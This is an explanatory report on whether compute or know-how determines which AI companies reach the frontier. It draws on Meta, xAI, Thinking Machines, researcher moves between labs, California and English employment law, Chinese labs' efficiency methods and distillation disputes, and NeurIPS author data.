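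The division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the model as a first step towards larger ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many tests into a single score, the Intelligence Index. On version 4.3 of the index, which it introduced in September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

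Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full on 12 October. Wonder Full scored 56 on the index, two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models*. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same scores as in September, so the September and October figures appear to come from the same version of the index. Among the models compared, Wonder Full came first on tests of legal and financial work and third on a test of health questions.

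The table lists these scores alongside Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips, in Nvidia H100 equivalents, each developer was using ten months earlier.

| Developer | Chips in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Best score listed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 53 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 53 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 58 |
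| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 56 |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Not listed |

Among the four developers with scores, the two that probably had the most chips scored lowest. This fits the idea that companies need compute to compete but know-how determines how they rank. However, the ranges overlap, many of the chips were serving customers, and the ranking depends on who released a model most recently. In November, OpenAI took second place with GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* puts that model three points behind Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2.

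### What else could explain Meta's recovery

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the start of the company's "ground-up overhaul" to fourteen months before the release, or about August 2025. In that time Meta moved from outside the leading group to second or third place, as one would expect if it had mainly lacked know-how and had managed to hire it. If chips had been enough, Llama 4 should have done better.

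More compute is the main rival explanation. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, but it used many of them to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Outside estimates suggest that Meta split its chips about evenly between that work and frontier AI in mid-2025. Epoch AI thinks the frontier division's share has probably grown since. Meta also signed large contracts for chips with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in late 2025, and it trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt.

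Meta's researchers compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Wonder Full on tasks they had targeted in post-training and on tasks they had not. Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than Muse Spark's results and its own score on the targeted tasks would have predicted. Meta attributes this to the Wonder series' larger and stronger base models (the models before post-training). At least some of the gain between April and October therefore came from scale, although someone also had to make the larger models work.

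Management could also explain part of Meta's gain. Meta says it rebuilt its training software from first principles, which a company can do only if its leaders are willing to abandon existing work. The new division had one clear purpose and the attention of the chief executive. Lambert describes directors at large laboratories delaying a release to get their own group's work into it, which suggests that such changes in management could help even without new researchers. Published methods also improved over the same period, but every competitor could use them, so they can't explain why Meta gained on the others.

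All of these may well have been necessary. The recruits probably wouldn't have come without the chips. According to Axios, leading researchers care about access to computing power and influence over what a company builds, besides pay. A company with ample chips can offer both, so chips help it buy know-how.

### xAI's fast start

Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with a founding team from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the University of Toronto. xAI therefore started with people who had worked on large models, but it lacked an organization, a data pipeline and chips.

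xAI got its chips very quickly. TBPN Digest (2025), which summarizes a technology talk show, reports that the company built a cluster of 200,000 chips in 214 days, using repurposed factories, Tesla batteries and improvised cooling. The cluster, Colossus, is in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI released its Grok 3 model in February 2025, nineteen months after the company was announced, and it came close to the leading models on published tests.

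xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. It scored 44.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while the next best model scored 26.9 per cent, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025). Its perfect score on a 2025 mathematics competition was less impressive, because the questions may have been in its training data. Unusually, xAI spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on the first stage of training.

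Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. The estimate is rough because Epoch had to assume how far xAI had scaled up from Grok 3. Even so, the estimated hours are about eight times the 30.8 million chip-hours that Meta reported for training its largest Llama 3 model a year earlier. xAI seems to have reached the frontier partly by using a great deal of compute. It is harder to tell whether xAI used more than rivals needed for a model of the same quality, since they don't publish comparable totals.

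xAI has since stayed near the leaders without keeping a lead. In August 2026 its Grok 4.6 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index and just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). A month later OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models.

The most telling evidence may be xAI's decision to rent out its chips. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its second data centre to Anthropic. Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. At the end of 2025, xAI was using only about 615,000 H100 equivalents in total. A company that believed chips were the main constraint on its own models would be reluctant to rent about half of them to a competitor.

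There are other ways to read the deal. Anthropic had more customers than it could serve, so it may have outbid xAI's own researchers for the chips to meet that demand, not because its scientists would use them better. xAI, now part of Musk's company SpaceX, was also planning to expand the second data centre to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, which would leave it with more compute than before. Mowshowitz nevertheless suggests in *AI #196* that SpaceX should probably give up on competing and rent its compute to others.

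Chips, money and experienced founders took xAI from nothing to near the frontier in about two years, but they haven't yet been enough to keep it in front. Because xAI had all three, its record doesn't show how it would have done with the same chips and less experienced people.

### Thinking Machines and the opposite shortage

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left in late 2024 and took 20 colleagues with her, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. Her new company, Thinking Machines Lab, also attracted OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. The company raised $2 billion in its first funding round at a $12 billion valuation, according to Exame's *Executivos deixam startup de Mira Murati e retornam à OpenAI* (2026).

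Few start-ups can have begun with more experience of training frontier models than Murati's Thinking Machines. Its $2 billion first round was also enormous, but OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented compute in 2025, so the whole round would have covered about six and a half weeks of that spending. Thinking Machines was therefore short of compute rather than know-how, the opposite of Meta's problem.

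By January 2026 the company had released one product, a service that lets customers adapt models to their own needs. That month it lost three senior researchers in a day. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Murati told a staff meeting she had fired Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, for poor performance and for talking to competitors. During the meeting, Luke Metz, another co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz resigned by text message. Within an hour, OpenAI announced that it had hired all three and said it had been planning the hires for several weeks. Two more people left the next day, one of them also for OpenAI.

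Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder, had already gone to Meta in October 2025. Lilian Weng left in July 2026, the fourth of the six co-founders to go in about ten months. In November a Russian business site reported that a third of the company's staff had left, some of them for Meta, and that the company was preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion (Statsenko, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*). Investors evidently thought the company still had something of value after the founders left.

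Thinking Machines has since released its own models, and they show that the people who remain can clearly train good ones. Inkling 2 Mini, for example, scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index in November. That is far below the leaders, but the model is small, and Artificial Analysis ranks it among the best for the number of weights it uses at a time.

Thinking Machines is weak evidence that know-how is of little use without compute, because it may never have meant to build a frontier model in its first two years, and the disputes among its leaders would have slowed it down with any number of chips. Anthropic also began with a group that left OpenAI, but its founders have had about four more years and started when a competitive training run cost far less. They raised the money for more than a million chips, and the company now leads the index. A team can evidently carry enough know-how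 out of one company to build another at the frontier, if it stays together and can pay for the compute.

### What a researcher carries

A researcher who changes jobs brings knowledge of what worked and what failed, judgement about what to try next, and useful contacts. The code, data, internal tools and most colleagues stay behind. When Tay moved from Google to Reka, for example, he still had his judgement but could no longer use Google's software.

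Knowledge of failures can be worth a lot because it is quick to pass on. Suppose a company has 40 ideas for improving its next model, and testing each at a useful scale costs $2 million, or $80 million in total. A recruit who remembers that 30 of them failed elsewhere could explain this in an afternoon and cut the cost to $20 million. The saving would be smaller in practice, since an idea that failed with one company's data or at one model size may succeed with different data or at another size, and the new employer might want to check.

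This kind of knowledge also goes out of date. A list of failed experiments from two years ago is about models nobody would build now. Judgement about which experiments are worth running probably lasts longer, though it too depends on having worked recently at large scale. A company must therefore keep hiring if it wants a rival's latest results, but it can get judgement by hiring one person and trying to keep them.

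When a recruit explains a result to colleagues, the company keeps that knowledge even if the recruit leaves. Jacob Coxon worked for three years at OpenAI on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, then spent a few months at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*. A recruit can answer many questions in a few months, but that is probably too short for colleagues to pick up the habits and instincts that come from working beside someone, which is the part of tacit knowledge that the laser builders and sapphire measurers found hardest to pass on.

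The same distinction applies to products. Catherine Wu helped turn Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from an internal experiment into one of the company's most successful products. She moved to OpenAI in November 2026 to take a leading role in its core products team, and Mint expects her experience to help Codex, OpenAI's rival tool. She knows which features customers wanted and which ones Anthropic dropped, but Anthropic keeps the records of how people use Claude Code.

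### One recruit or a whole team

In June 2026 Google lost two of its best-known researchers in the same week. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the Transformer and helped lead development of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Southern (2026) reported both moves in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*.

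Four months later, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google was still competitive without Shazeer, but much of the work on Argon must have been done before he left. It is also hard to credit him with OpenAI's progress since June, because OpenAI has a large staff and was adding chips throughout. If one person makes a big difference, it will probably show up in the design of models released a year or more after the move, and by then many other things will have changed.

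Hiring several people who have already worked together also brings in some organizational know-how. They know whose results to trust and who should decide what, and they already share a vocabulary. OpenAI may have gained even more by rehiring Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, because they could rejoin old colleagues and brought a year of outside experience.

Meta had the harder task of making a team out of researchers it hired individually from several companies. It released Muse Spark eight months after its overhaul began, and took another six months to produce a model near the top of the index. A team that arrived together might have been faster, but few existing teams are both large enough for a project of that size and willing to leave all at once.

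Axios reports that several of Meta's most prized recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI. Meta still caught up. Perhaps those who left had already passed on what they knew, enough good people remained, or the chips mattered more than any individual recruit. Each of these explanations makes it less likely that Meta's success depended on a few irreplaceable people.

### How much movement is there?

Luke Metz, who made some of the best-known moves discussed here, changed employers twice in eight months. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) attributes the news of his second move to a person familiar with it.

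| Person | Left | Joined | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Thinking Machines | Meta | October 2025 |
| Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz | Thinking Machines | OpenAI | January 2026 |
| Noam Shazeer | Google | OpenAI | June 2026 |
| John Jumper | Google | Anthropic | June 2026 |
| Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines | OpenAI | July 2026 |
| Luke Metz | OpenAI | Meta | August 2026 |
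| Catherine Wu | Anthropic | OpenAI | November 2026 |

OpenAI gained six people in this table and lost one, but the table doesn't show the overall flow between companies. Reporters write about famous people who leave and seldom about those who stay. Calculating a retention rate requires the number of people who could have left, which is public for very few companies. The closest figure is the reported loss of a third of the staff at Thinking Machines, a small company in trouble. Anthropic, by contrast, has grown so quickly that even dozens of departures would have been a small share of its staff.

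An average retention rate could also hide the losses that matter most. If Lambert is right that a small core group makes the final decisions on data and design, a company could keep 95 per cent of its employees and still be in difficulty because the five per cent who left included members of that group. Axios points out that frequent departures also make companies pay repeatedly for the same few people.

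Few of the reasons researchers gave for moving had much to do with where their knowledge would be most useful. Weng said that being a co-founder was damaging her health and that she wanted a more focused job. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026) describes months of severe illness. At OpenAI, she was reportedly going to work on using AI systems to improve later ones. Other researchers wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before the companies went public, or feared that AI would soon do enough of their work to reduce their earnings.

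Researchers who move from one company to another don't add to the industry's supply of experienced researchers, but they do spread what they know. If leading researchers regularly work at two or three of the same few companies, none of those companies is likely to keep an important method to itself for long. A rich company can then catch up by hiring, as Meta seems to have done, but it must expect to lose its own secrets in the same way.

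### What the law allows

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters, does little to stop a researcher from joining a competitor. Its courts don't enforce non-compete clauses, which forbid an employee to work for a rival after leaving. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains that the state's courts have also rejected inevitable disclosure, the argument that someone in a very similar new job is bound to use a former employer's secrets. Employers can make this argument in many other places, but a California court rejected it in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* in 2002 because it would have turned an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete clause.

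An employer in California can still sue over trade secrets, but it must show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used one, not just that a new employee knows something valuable. xAI had trouble meeting this requirement when it sued OpenAI in September 2025, a month after suing a former employee. It alleged that eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer, and that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code and other confidential material at about the time they accepted OpenAI's offers.

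Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she said, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. She dismissed the amended complaint on 15 June, and xAI can't file the claim again, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI encouraged Li to take secrets, or that Li revealed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* reports. The ruling concerned only OpenAI's conduct and didn't settle the separate suit against the former employee.

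Apple has also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI itself used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, though Axios doesn't say how many are AI researchers. If Apple can prove its claim, it will have the kind of evidence that Judge Lin found missing from xAI's complaint.

In practice, these rules restrict tacit knowledge less than explicit knowledge, which a recruit can more easily leave behind. Copying a file leaves a trace that a court can examine. The knowledge that a certain data mixture failed may also be a trade secret, since American law can protect negative results, but the former employer will struggle to prove that anybody used it. A general sense of which experiments are promising belongs to the researcher.

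Employers in England have more power to delay an employee's move to a rival. English courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. Employers can also hold people to a long notice period and, if their contracts allow it, keep them at home on full pay until it ends, which is called garden leave. These powers matter for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Meta needed only six months to get from Muse Spark to Muse Wonder, so a six-month delay could make much of what a recruit knows about a rival's plans useless, though it would do far less harm to the recruit's judgement.

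## Can a company with fewer chips keep up with the leaders?

A shortage of chips has not stopped the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot from competing with the leaders. They build good models with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute, and sometimes less. In 2026 the best Chinese models stayed between three and nine months behind the best American ones, depending on the test.

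### How large the gap in compute is

Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute over a year ending in 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 35 times MiniMax's figure and 23 times Z.ai's. Moonshot's budget is harder to judge, but the company recently gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Anthropic spends $150 million on compute in about a day and a half.

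Epoch AI also estimates how many operations went into training particular models, and scores the models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
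| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 using about an eleventh of the compute, though it came nearly six months later. The scores are uncertain by several points, and Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. The figures also leave out research compute. If Moonshot learned from OpenAI's experiments or trained on another company's model outputs, its total doesn't include the compute used to produce them.

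### Inventing better methods

Epoch AI describes three ways for a company with little compute to keep up: invent better methods, reproduce other companies' methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Only new methods could take it past the leaders.

DeepSeek has the best-known inventions for getting more out of limited chips. One of them, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. Normally, the computer stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. In a long document, these lists can fill much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method compresses them into one much shorter list and recovers what the model needs from it at each step. The same chips can then serve more users or handle longer documents.

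The other, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. An older method trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well each answer will score. Training then favours answers that beat the prediction. GRPO does without the second model. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward depends on how it compares with the others:

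advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

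A shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to look for savings like these. Epoch AI adds that a company with small training runs can try an unusual design at less risk than a leader, whose failed run would cost far more. More recently, Z.ai claimed that a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, match models with two to three trillion. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed this.

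But the leaders also have good researchers, and they can test more ideas. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek, which others cite as proof that China can train its own talent, had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. Qian also thinks the compute shortage makes Chinese laboratories less attractive to researchers because they have less freedom to try things there. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

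Many of the most important methods, including reasoning models and Transformer-based language models, came from OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that having a lot of compute helps companies invent new methods. It accepts that some of these ideas may not have needed much compute, and that the pattern could then reflect where the best researchers chose to work. In any case, DeepSeek's memory saving is at least as useful to a rival with a million chips as it is to DeepSeek.

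### Reproducing what the leaders have done

In September 2024, OpenAI showed o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of the model's reasoning and published little about the training, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the technique. DeepSeek was probably more than four months behind, since OpenAI must have had a working version for some time before it announced o1.

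DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is a clearer example because the people who copied it were academics with modest resources. DeepMind had described its approach only in outline. Within seven months a small team had worked out the missing parts and built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2 per cent for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind didn't publish its full method until the day the team's paper came out. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the team used half as much compute as DeepMind.

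In both cases the imitators knew that the goal was achievable and had a rough idea of how to reach it. That saved them much searching, since they didn't have to wonder whether a failed attempt meant the approach was hopeless. The British and French laser laboratories that Collins studied were only about six months behind the Canadians. Capable groups seem to need months rather than years to reproduce a result whose details they have never seen.

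Copying still leaves a company behind. If a final training run takes three months, a company that understood a rival's new model perfectly on the day of its release would match it three months later, and the rival would have made further progress by then. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend most of their research compute on something other than final runs, so copying evidently doesn't let them skip the experiments. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying alone could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

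### How distillation works

Distillation in the original sense trains a small "student" model to match the probabilities a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives one word 60 per cent, another 30 and a third 10, the student learns to match all three numbers. A rival that uses a commercial model usually sees only the text the model produces. The rival can still collect many questions and answers, discard the bad ones, and train its own model to predict the answers token by token. It can also use the commercial model to grade its own model's work or to write new tasks for reinforcement learning.

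DeepSeek openly used this technique with its R1 model. The company generated about 800,000 examples, some 4 billion tokens, and trained several of Alibaba's existing Qwen 2.5 models on them. Epoch AI gives the results in percentages. AIME is a school mathematics competition, MATH is an easier set of competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Weights in use at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
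|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

How much compute distillation appears to save depends on the test. The smallest student keeps 86 per cent of the teacher's score on MATH, which suggests a saving of a hundredfold or more, but it keeps less than half on GPQA. Epoch AI also considered broader evidence, such as the fact that Olmo 3 was trained on a sixth as many tokens as its rivals and that users notice little difference between GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini. It concluded, without much confidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

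Reinforcement learning limits the saving further. A student model can imitate a teacher model's reasoning, but to become good at long tasks it usually needs to practise and learn from its own mistakes. Leaders now devote much more compute to reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026.

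### Anthropic's accusations and the replies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

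Anthropic made larger accusations in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the alleged figures: more than 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million for Z.ai in June and July. Some of these exchanges were allegedly questions that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed on to Claude from their own customers, so the totals don't measure how much text the companies trained on.

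None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Moonshot has since denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's design. China's commerce ministry said that American officials' claims of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The FBI and other American agencies had named six Chinese companies in a warning two days before Anthropic's September report, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* adds that Google and OpenAI had made similar accusations in February.

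Anthropic says it traced the accounts to the companies through network addresses and other records, and that some of its industry partners saw the same activity, but outsiders can't check this. People also disagree about what would count as wrongdoing. Distillation is a standard technique that Anthropic uses on its own models, and Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins.

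The other question is how much the companies gained. Anthropic claims that China's rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has an interest in saying so, because it supports American controls on chip exports to China and the claim helps it argue that those controls work. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Lambert suggests, MiniMax would have collected more than 100 billion tokens, which he thinks is enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only 1.5 billion, less than half of what it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. On those numbers, copying Claude can't explain much of DeepSeek's success before 2026, though DeepSeek may have distilled other companies' models too. The July figure is about 80 times larger and could matter much more.

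### How far behind they are now

Most measurements of the lag behind the leaders cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many of the best are Chinese, but the Chinese company Alibaba keeps its strongest models closed. On its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI measured a lag of 3 months in an earlier comparison and 4 months in May 2026, which its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results on narrower tests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate for cyber skills by the UK's AI Security Institute. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index.

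| Test | Date | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AI Security Institute, cyber skills | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These lags measure the time since a closed model first reached the same score. They can look small even when the leader is well ahead, because the leader may have just released a much better model. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

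The most recent comparisons differ on how far Chinese models trail American ones. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that on 5 October Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese model only 3 per cent behind the American leader on LiveBench, a set of reasoning tasks, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated a lag of up to nine months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro then scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

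The later estimate is probably more accurate about the frontier. The two LiveBench scores were 81.1 and 83.4 out of 100, and when the leaders already score that high, they have little room to show an advantage. However, Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index to include tests on which Chinese models do worse, so its figures can't show how quickly the gap has grown. Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models* found that these models were almost twice as far behind on private tests, whose questions developers can't see in advance, although poor service from the companies that host the models could explain part of the difference.

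### Two explanations for a steady lag

From October 2025 to May 2026, the lag on Epoch AI's index hardly changed. One explanation is that know-how spreads quickly. If a capable company needs four months to work out what a leader has done and train its own model, it will always be about four months behind, even with fewer chips.

Another possibility is that compute determines how far behind a follower is. Suppose a follower knows everything the leader knows but has a tenth of the compute. It will match today's leader once growth in its compute and improvements in methods are together worth a tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on it has, and methods improve threefold a year, the combined growth is twelvefold a year and the follower catches up to today's leader in about eleven months. The lag stays at eleven months as long as the follower has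 a tenth of the leader's compute.

The measured lags of four to seven months are shorter than that. With twelvefold growth, they imply a disadvantage of only 2.3 to 4.3 times in effective compute. A company with a tenth of the chips must therefore get two to four times as much from each operation as the leader does. Epoch AI's guess that distillation saves several-fold would explain this without any superior methods, but so would a few good inventions. The calculation is rough and depends heavily on the growth rates, but it suggests that know-how closes part of the gap and that the remaining lag comes from having less compute.

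Z.ai missed its November 2026 date for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report in The Business Times. Another source said the same safeguards had slowed Moonshot, which had started to distil models from Google and Meta instead. If these accounts are right, access to the leaders' outputs had given these companies at least several weeks of progress.

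On 19 November, the United States began to require licences for Chinese companies to rent advanced computing power abroad above the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips, a tiny cluster by frontier standards. According to one of Reuters' sources, Moonshot expects its usual six months between major models to become twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and doesn't think computing power available in China could fill the gap. Moonshot's researchers would know as much as before, so such a delay would be strong evidence that access to chips limits how quickly it can release models. For now, the delay is only an anonymous forecast, and the safeguards against distillation will make the rule's effect harder to isolate.

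### What an algorithmic secret is worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that methods matter about as much as chips. He estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, which compounds to a factor of 10 to 100 over two to four years. He reasoned that if American laboratories protected their secrets, the advantage could be worth a cluster of chips 10 to 100 times as large, but he thought they were protecting those secrets badly.

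Epoch AI concludes instead that compute is the largest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Aschenbrenner was writing about secrets that a company keeps and Epoch AI about methods that mostly spread to other companies. The value of a secret depends on how long it lasts. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a company whose methods are four months ahead of everyone else's has the equivalent of about 1.4 times as much compute. It would need to stay about two years ahead for a tenfold advantage.

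Some of Epoch AI's own figures support Aschenbrenner's view that methods are worth a great deal. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about a fifth as much compute as the original GPT-4 and scored about 20 points higher less than three years later. Grok 4 used about 7.5 times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored no better. A company that somehow had the methods of 2025 in 2023, and kept them secret, would have been far ahead of competitors with many times as many chips.

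The speed at which rivals copy advances is evidence against the long-term advantage Aschenbrenner described. DeepSeek followed o1 in about four months, and even academics came close to AlphaFold 2 in seven. Once a model is on sale, rivals can study what it does, and hearing that something works is often enough to start them looking in the right place. A method that rivals can't infer from a finished product, such as a cheaper way to run experiments, might stay secret for longer. That advantage would have to come mostly from such methods, or from models that a company uses for its own research and never releases.

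## Does the movement of researchers between countries shift the frontier?

Many of the people who build American AI models grew up in China, and some founders of Chinese AI companies trained in the United States. If know-how travels mainly with people, a country should gain on its rivals when experienced researchers settle there. AI research has shifted towards China since 2019, mostly because more Chinese graduates stay in China and, to a lesser extent, because more of them return. It is harder to tell whether this has moved the frontier, because the main datasets cover many thousands of authors, while perhaps a few hundred people work on each frontier model.

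### Who publishes at the leading conference

The best-known figures come from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, studied the authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* explains that the team drew a random sample of accepted papers and looked up each author's career on LinkedIn and personal websites. It treated the country of an author's first degree as the country of origin. In 2026 The Economist applied the same method to the December 2025 conference. Some of the earlier figures below come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

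| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers sampled | 175 | 186 | 600 |
| Authors sampled | 675 | 867 | Almost 4,000 |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 47% | About 50% |
| Authors working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Authors with a Chinese first degree who were in China | About a third | 58% | 68% |

MacroPolo puts the margin of error for its 2022 sample at seven percentage points, so the large changes since 2019 are real. But these are changes in share, and NeurIPS grew from 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 to more than 5,000 in 2025. American institutions therefore had more authors there in 2025 than in 2019, even though their share had nearly halved.

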